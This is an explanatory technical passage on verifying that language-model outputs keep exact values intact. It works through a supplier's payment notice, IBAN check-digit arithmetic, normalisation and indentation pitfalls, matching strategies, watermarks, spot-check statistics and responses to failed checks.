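The inventory for the original notice contains the order number, the account number and the confirmation link, once each. The program skips the copy of PO-4471-B8 inside the link, so it detects a wrong order line even when the link is correct.

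| Change in the output | Report |
|---|---|
| The order line has PO-4417-B8 | PO-4471-B8: 1 in source, 0 in output. PO-4417-B8: 0 in source, 1 in output |
| The link has lost its last character | Original link: 1 and 0. Shortened link: 0 and 1 |
| The account number also appears in a closing reminder | Account number: 1 and 2 |
| The account number comes before the order number | Order changed |
| "shall" has become "should" | Nothing |
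| The sentence about the new account is missing | Nothing |

The test in Haque and colleagues' experiment only looked for each expected number somewhere in the output, so it would miss the third and fourth changes. Neither change is necessarily a mistake. A translator may have to reorder a sentence, so a change of order should prompt a closer look instead of an automatic rejection. But checking the order can show that the model has swapped two account numbers, which a count alone would miss.

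For a summary, the program should look only for the required items, but still report any item that isn't in the source.

### The check digits in the account number

An international bank account number contains its own test. A program moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number from A = 10 to Z = 35, and divides by 97. A valid number leaves a remainder of 1. For Harrow's account:

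| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the spaces | GB82WEST12345698765432 |
| Move the first four characters | WEST12345698765432GB82 |
| Replace the letters | 3214282912345698765432161182 |
| Divide by 97 | Remainder 1 |

If the model writes 5678 instead of 5698, one digit falls by 2. That digit has 13 others after it in the long number, so its value falls by 2 × 10¹³. Dividing 10¹³ by 97 leaves a remainder of 15, so the long number's remainder falls by 30, from 1 to −29. This is equivalent to a remainder of 68 instead of 1, so the number fails the test.

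Every change to a single digit fails the test in the same way. It adds or subtracts d × 10ᵏ, where d is between 1 and 9 and k is the number of digits that follow. Since 97 is prime and divides neither 10 nor d, it can't divide d × 10ᵏ, so the remainder changes. The test also catches a swap of two neighbouring digits, which changes the total by 9 × d × 10ᵏ, where d is now the difference between the two digits.

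The test can miss larger changes. A random wrong number in the right format has about a 1 in 97 chance of passing. For example, adding 97 to the last eight digits of Harrow's number gives GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7655 29, which also leaves a remainder of 1. Any genuine account number passes, including another supplier's or a fraudster's, so the test can't replace comparing the number with the source. It is most useful when no reliable source text exists, such as when a program has read the number from a scan. If the number in the source fails the test, the model should leave it unchanged and flag it.

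### Which differences to ignore

Normalisation prevents false alarms, but the right amount depends on the kind of span.

| Difference | Usually harmless in | Can hide an error in |
|---|---|---|
| ñ as one character, or as n with a separate tilde | Names and prose | File names, where some systems treat the two as different |
| No-break space or ordinary space | Prose | Code, because Python rejects a no-break space between words |
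| Line breaks and repeated spaces | Prose | Code, where indentation can carry meaning |
| Curly or straight quotation marks | Prose | Code, because Python needs straight ones around a piece of text |
| Capital or small letters | The first word of a quotation | Keys, links, and defined terms such as "Supplier" |

The Unicode Consortium recommends NFC for general text and considers NFKC and NFKD most appropriate for restricted uses such as identifiers. NFKC would match an order number typed in the wide letters of a Japanese keyboard with the ordinary version. None of the four forms merges the Latin B with the identical-looking Cyrillic В, so PO-4471-В8 with the Cyrillic letter would rightly fail the check.

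Spaces are the most dangerous thing to ignore in code. Suppose Harrow's discount rule also gave free delivery on large orders:

```
if qty >= 40:
    discount = 0.05
    free_delivery = True
```

If the model loses the indentation of the last line, every order gets free delivery:

```
if qty >= 40:
    discount = 0.05
free_delivery = True
```

A check that ignores spaces treats the two versions as identical.

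*Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (Davineni, 2026) tested edits to YAML, a configuration file format in which indentation shows which settings belong together. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 415 patches, each meant to change one value. A standard patching program with tolerant settings applied 96% of them, but 14.0% of the applied patches changed the wrong place or damaged a neighbouring value without any error message. When the program also ignored spaces, that share rose to 20.2%. Nearly all the tasks involved a single file, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

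In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) applied 640 prepared edits to Python files after shifting lines or changing the indentation. Search and replace that ignored differences in spacing never changed the wrong place, because it made no edit when the text matched more than once. When the program instead used the first match, 2.3% of the edits went wrong without warning. Ignoring spacing is therefore much safer when the program requires a unique match.

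A program should normalise only temporary copies for the comparison and leave the output itself alone.

### Exact words in the wrong place

A summary of Harrow's notice could attribute "We will recieve the goods on Friday" to Harrow instead of the customer's warehouse manager. An exact search would still find the quotation, but readers would think Harrow was waiting for a delivery. The search also wouldn't detect that "We will pay the invoice, but not before Friday" had been cut to "We will pay the invoice". Moving a quotation can also change its meaning. If the sentence about receiving goods came after a question about replacement valves, it would seem to refer to the replacements.

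Short numbers can also match inside longer ones. If Harrow's deadline were 12 days, a search for "12" would succeed even after the deadline had disappeared, because the account number contains 1234 and the link contains 20261218. Requiring that no digit come directly before or after the match solves this case. But a search for "40" would still match the start of "40.5", so the rule has to cover decimal points and thousands separators too.

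Exact quotations can also fail to support the claim beside them. In the clinical test, Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of all claims. Usually they supported part of the claim. One answer recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy and quoted a passage that didn't mention when to start. When Zhang and colleagues had another model search the guideline sections for the missing evidence, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. The source therefore supported most of the claims, but a reader couldn't have confirmed many of them from the quotations alone.

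### Comparing structure and meaning

A structured comparison can catch some of these errors because it checks what each value belongs to. Davineni's test parsed the original and edited files, confirmed that the intended field had the new value, and looked for changes in the other fields. For a table of suppliers, a similar program could check that each account number is still beside the right company, even if the row order has changed.

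The parser determines which changes the program can find. Many YAML parsers discard comments, so the program would miss a warning deleted from a comment. Laban and colleagues tested their own parsers by removing parts of a document and confirming that the score fell in proportion. Anyone who builds a check can similarly test it by planting a few errors of the kinds it needs to catch.

A general measure of similarity would save the work of writing a parser for every type of document. Laban and colleagues tested eight such measures, including edit distance, comparisons of embeddings, and GPT-5.4 as a judge, on 9,851 documents from DELEGATE-52. They calculated how well each measure's ranking of the documents agreed with the ranking by their parser-based scores, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

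GPT-5.4 did best, with a correlation of 0.634. This fell to 0.474 on the harder cases, where the edited document was within 20% of the original's length. These are the relevant cases for silent alterations. Squaring 0.474 gives 22%, which is the basis for the claim that generic measures capture at most 25% of the variance. The same calculation gives 40% on the full set, largely because any measure can recognise an empty or badly shortened document.

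The measures also erred in different directions. Edit distance and similar methods penalised harmless rewording, while the embeddings and the model judges gave high scores to documents with serious errors. Some of the disagreement may come from the parsers, which Laban and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect. But a judge that gives a damaged document a high score is unreliable for checking that an account number survived.

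Model judges seem more reliable on narrow questions. In the clinical test, the judge was given one question, one claim and its quotations, and assessed how far the quotations supported the claim. On 70 cases, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.86 and 0.81, and their agreement with each other was 0.85, where 0 is chance level. Both annotators also wrote the paper, so independent reviewers might agree less. For Harrow's notice, "Who wrote this sentence, according to the source?" is a better question for a judge than "Do these two documents mean the same?"

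### Error-correcting watermarks

A newer technique lets a program find edits without the original. *Anchor-ECC* (Deng, Siddeek and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's vocabulary into two large groups, which stand for 0 and 1, and a set of 150 boundary words. As the model writes, the system steers its choice of tokens so that each block of seven forms one of ten permitted patterns of 0s and 1s, followed by a boundary word. Only ten of the 128 possible patterns are permitted, so a later edit often produces one that isn't.

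At the strongest setting, the system flagged more than 99.6% of blocks with random edits in text from three small models. It also wrongly flagged 0.3% to 7.5% of untouched blocks. When a language model made more natural edits to one model's text, detection fell to 92%, partly because a replacement word can belong to the same group as the original.

This works only for text that a model generated with the watermark. Harrow's notice already exists, and adding a watermark would mean changing its words. A watermark also can't reveal a copying error, because a wrong digit the model writes becomes part of the marked text. Steering the model's choice of tokens could even cause errors, since an exact copy leaves no choice.

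It also makes ordinary text worse. At the strongest setting, Qwen3 8B's perplexity rose from about 2 to 67, or to 30 with a larger set of boundary words. Perplexity is higher when a text's words are less predictable to the model. The weakest setting did less harm but found only about a quarter of the edited blocks.

### Why spot checks miss errors

Reviewing a small sample of documents gives little assurance when errors are rare. Suppose each document has 40 protected spans and each span survives with a probability of 0.999, independently of the others. The chance that a document is undamaged is

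0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.961,

so about 4% of documents contain at least one error. In a batch of 1,000, that is about 39 documents. If a reviewer checks 20 documents perfectly, the chance of finding no damaged ones is

0.961²⁰ ≈ 0.45.

Nearly half of such reviews would therefore find nothing wrong. The reviewer would need to check 75 documents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was damaged. If the reviewer overlooked half of the damaged documents, the chance of finding nothing in a review of 20 would rise to 67%.

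Finding no damage in a sample of 20 documents is also weak evidence that the whole batch is intact. If 14% of the documents were damaged, about 5% of random samples that size would still contain no damaged ones. Errors may cluster in long documents or in one type of form, so a sample should include enough of both.

Checking all 40 spans in every document takes almost no effort with a program. Reviewers can then spend their time on what the program can't check, such as whether a quotation is attributed to the right speaker.

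### What to do when a check fails

The program can restore the original text, rerun the model, withhold the document, or flag the problem for a person.

Restoring is best when it is clear which text belongs where. The source notice has only one account number, so if the output also has one and it differs, the program can safely replace it. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) describes a system that restores evidence sentences in citation checks. The model sometimes paraphrases or shortens a source sentence, so a program matches the model's version to the original. It looks first for an identical sentence, then for one that contains the model's text or is contained in it. Restoring is riskier when the source has several similar items. A program that picks the closest match could replace a damaged account number with the wrong supplier's.

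Retrying is suited to occasional slips. In the example with 40 spans, one retry would leave about 0.15% of documents damaged (0.039²) if the attempts were independent. Often they aren't, because a model that corrects "recieve" once will probably do so again. Davineni allowed up to two retries after failed patches and included the error message in the request. With a strict patching program, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose only from 1.2% to 10.8%. A retry can also damage a span that was right the first time, so the program has to repeat every check.

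Refusing to edit without an exact match prevents silent damage but leaves more edits undone. In Althoubi's tests on altered files, exact search and replace made no silent errors but completed only 17.6% of the edits. Approximate matching completed 97.7% and put the other 2.3% in the wrong place. On edits with several parts, approximate matching made silent errors at a rate of up to 39%. Exact matching is justified for a payment instruction because a delayed notice does less harm than a misdirected payment.

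The program can flag the problem if the document is still useful despite it. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses whether research papers are original, marks any quotation it can't find in the source. It also withdraws any judgement that an earlier paper undermines a claim of originality if no verified quotation supports that judgement. Its matching is loose, with a pass mark of 0.6 out of 1, so a quotation missing one important word could still pass.

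A useful flag gives the expected text, the text in the output and the location. A clerk can resolve "Order number: expected PO-4471-B8, found PO-4417-B8" in a few seconds. With only a general warning that the document may contain errors, the clerk would have to search the whole notice for two swapped digits.
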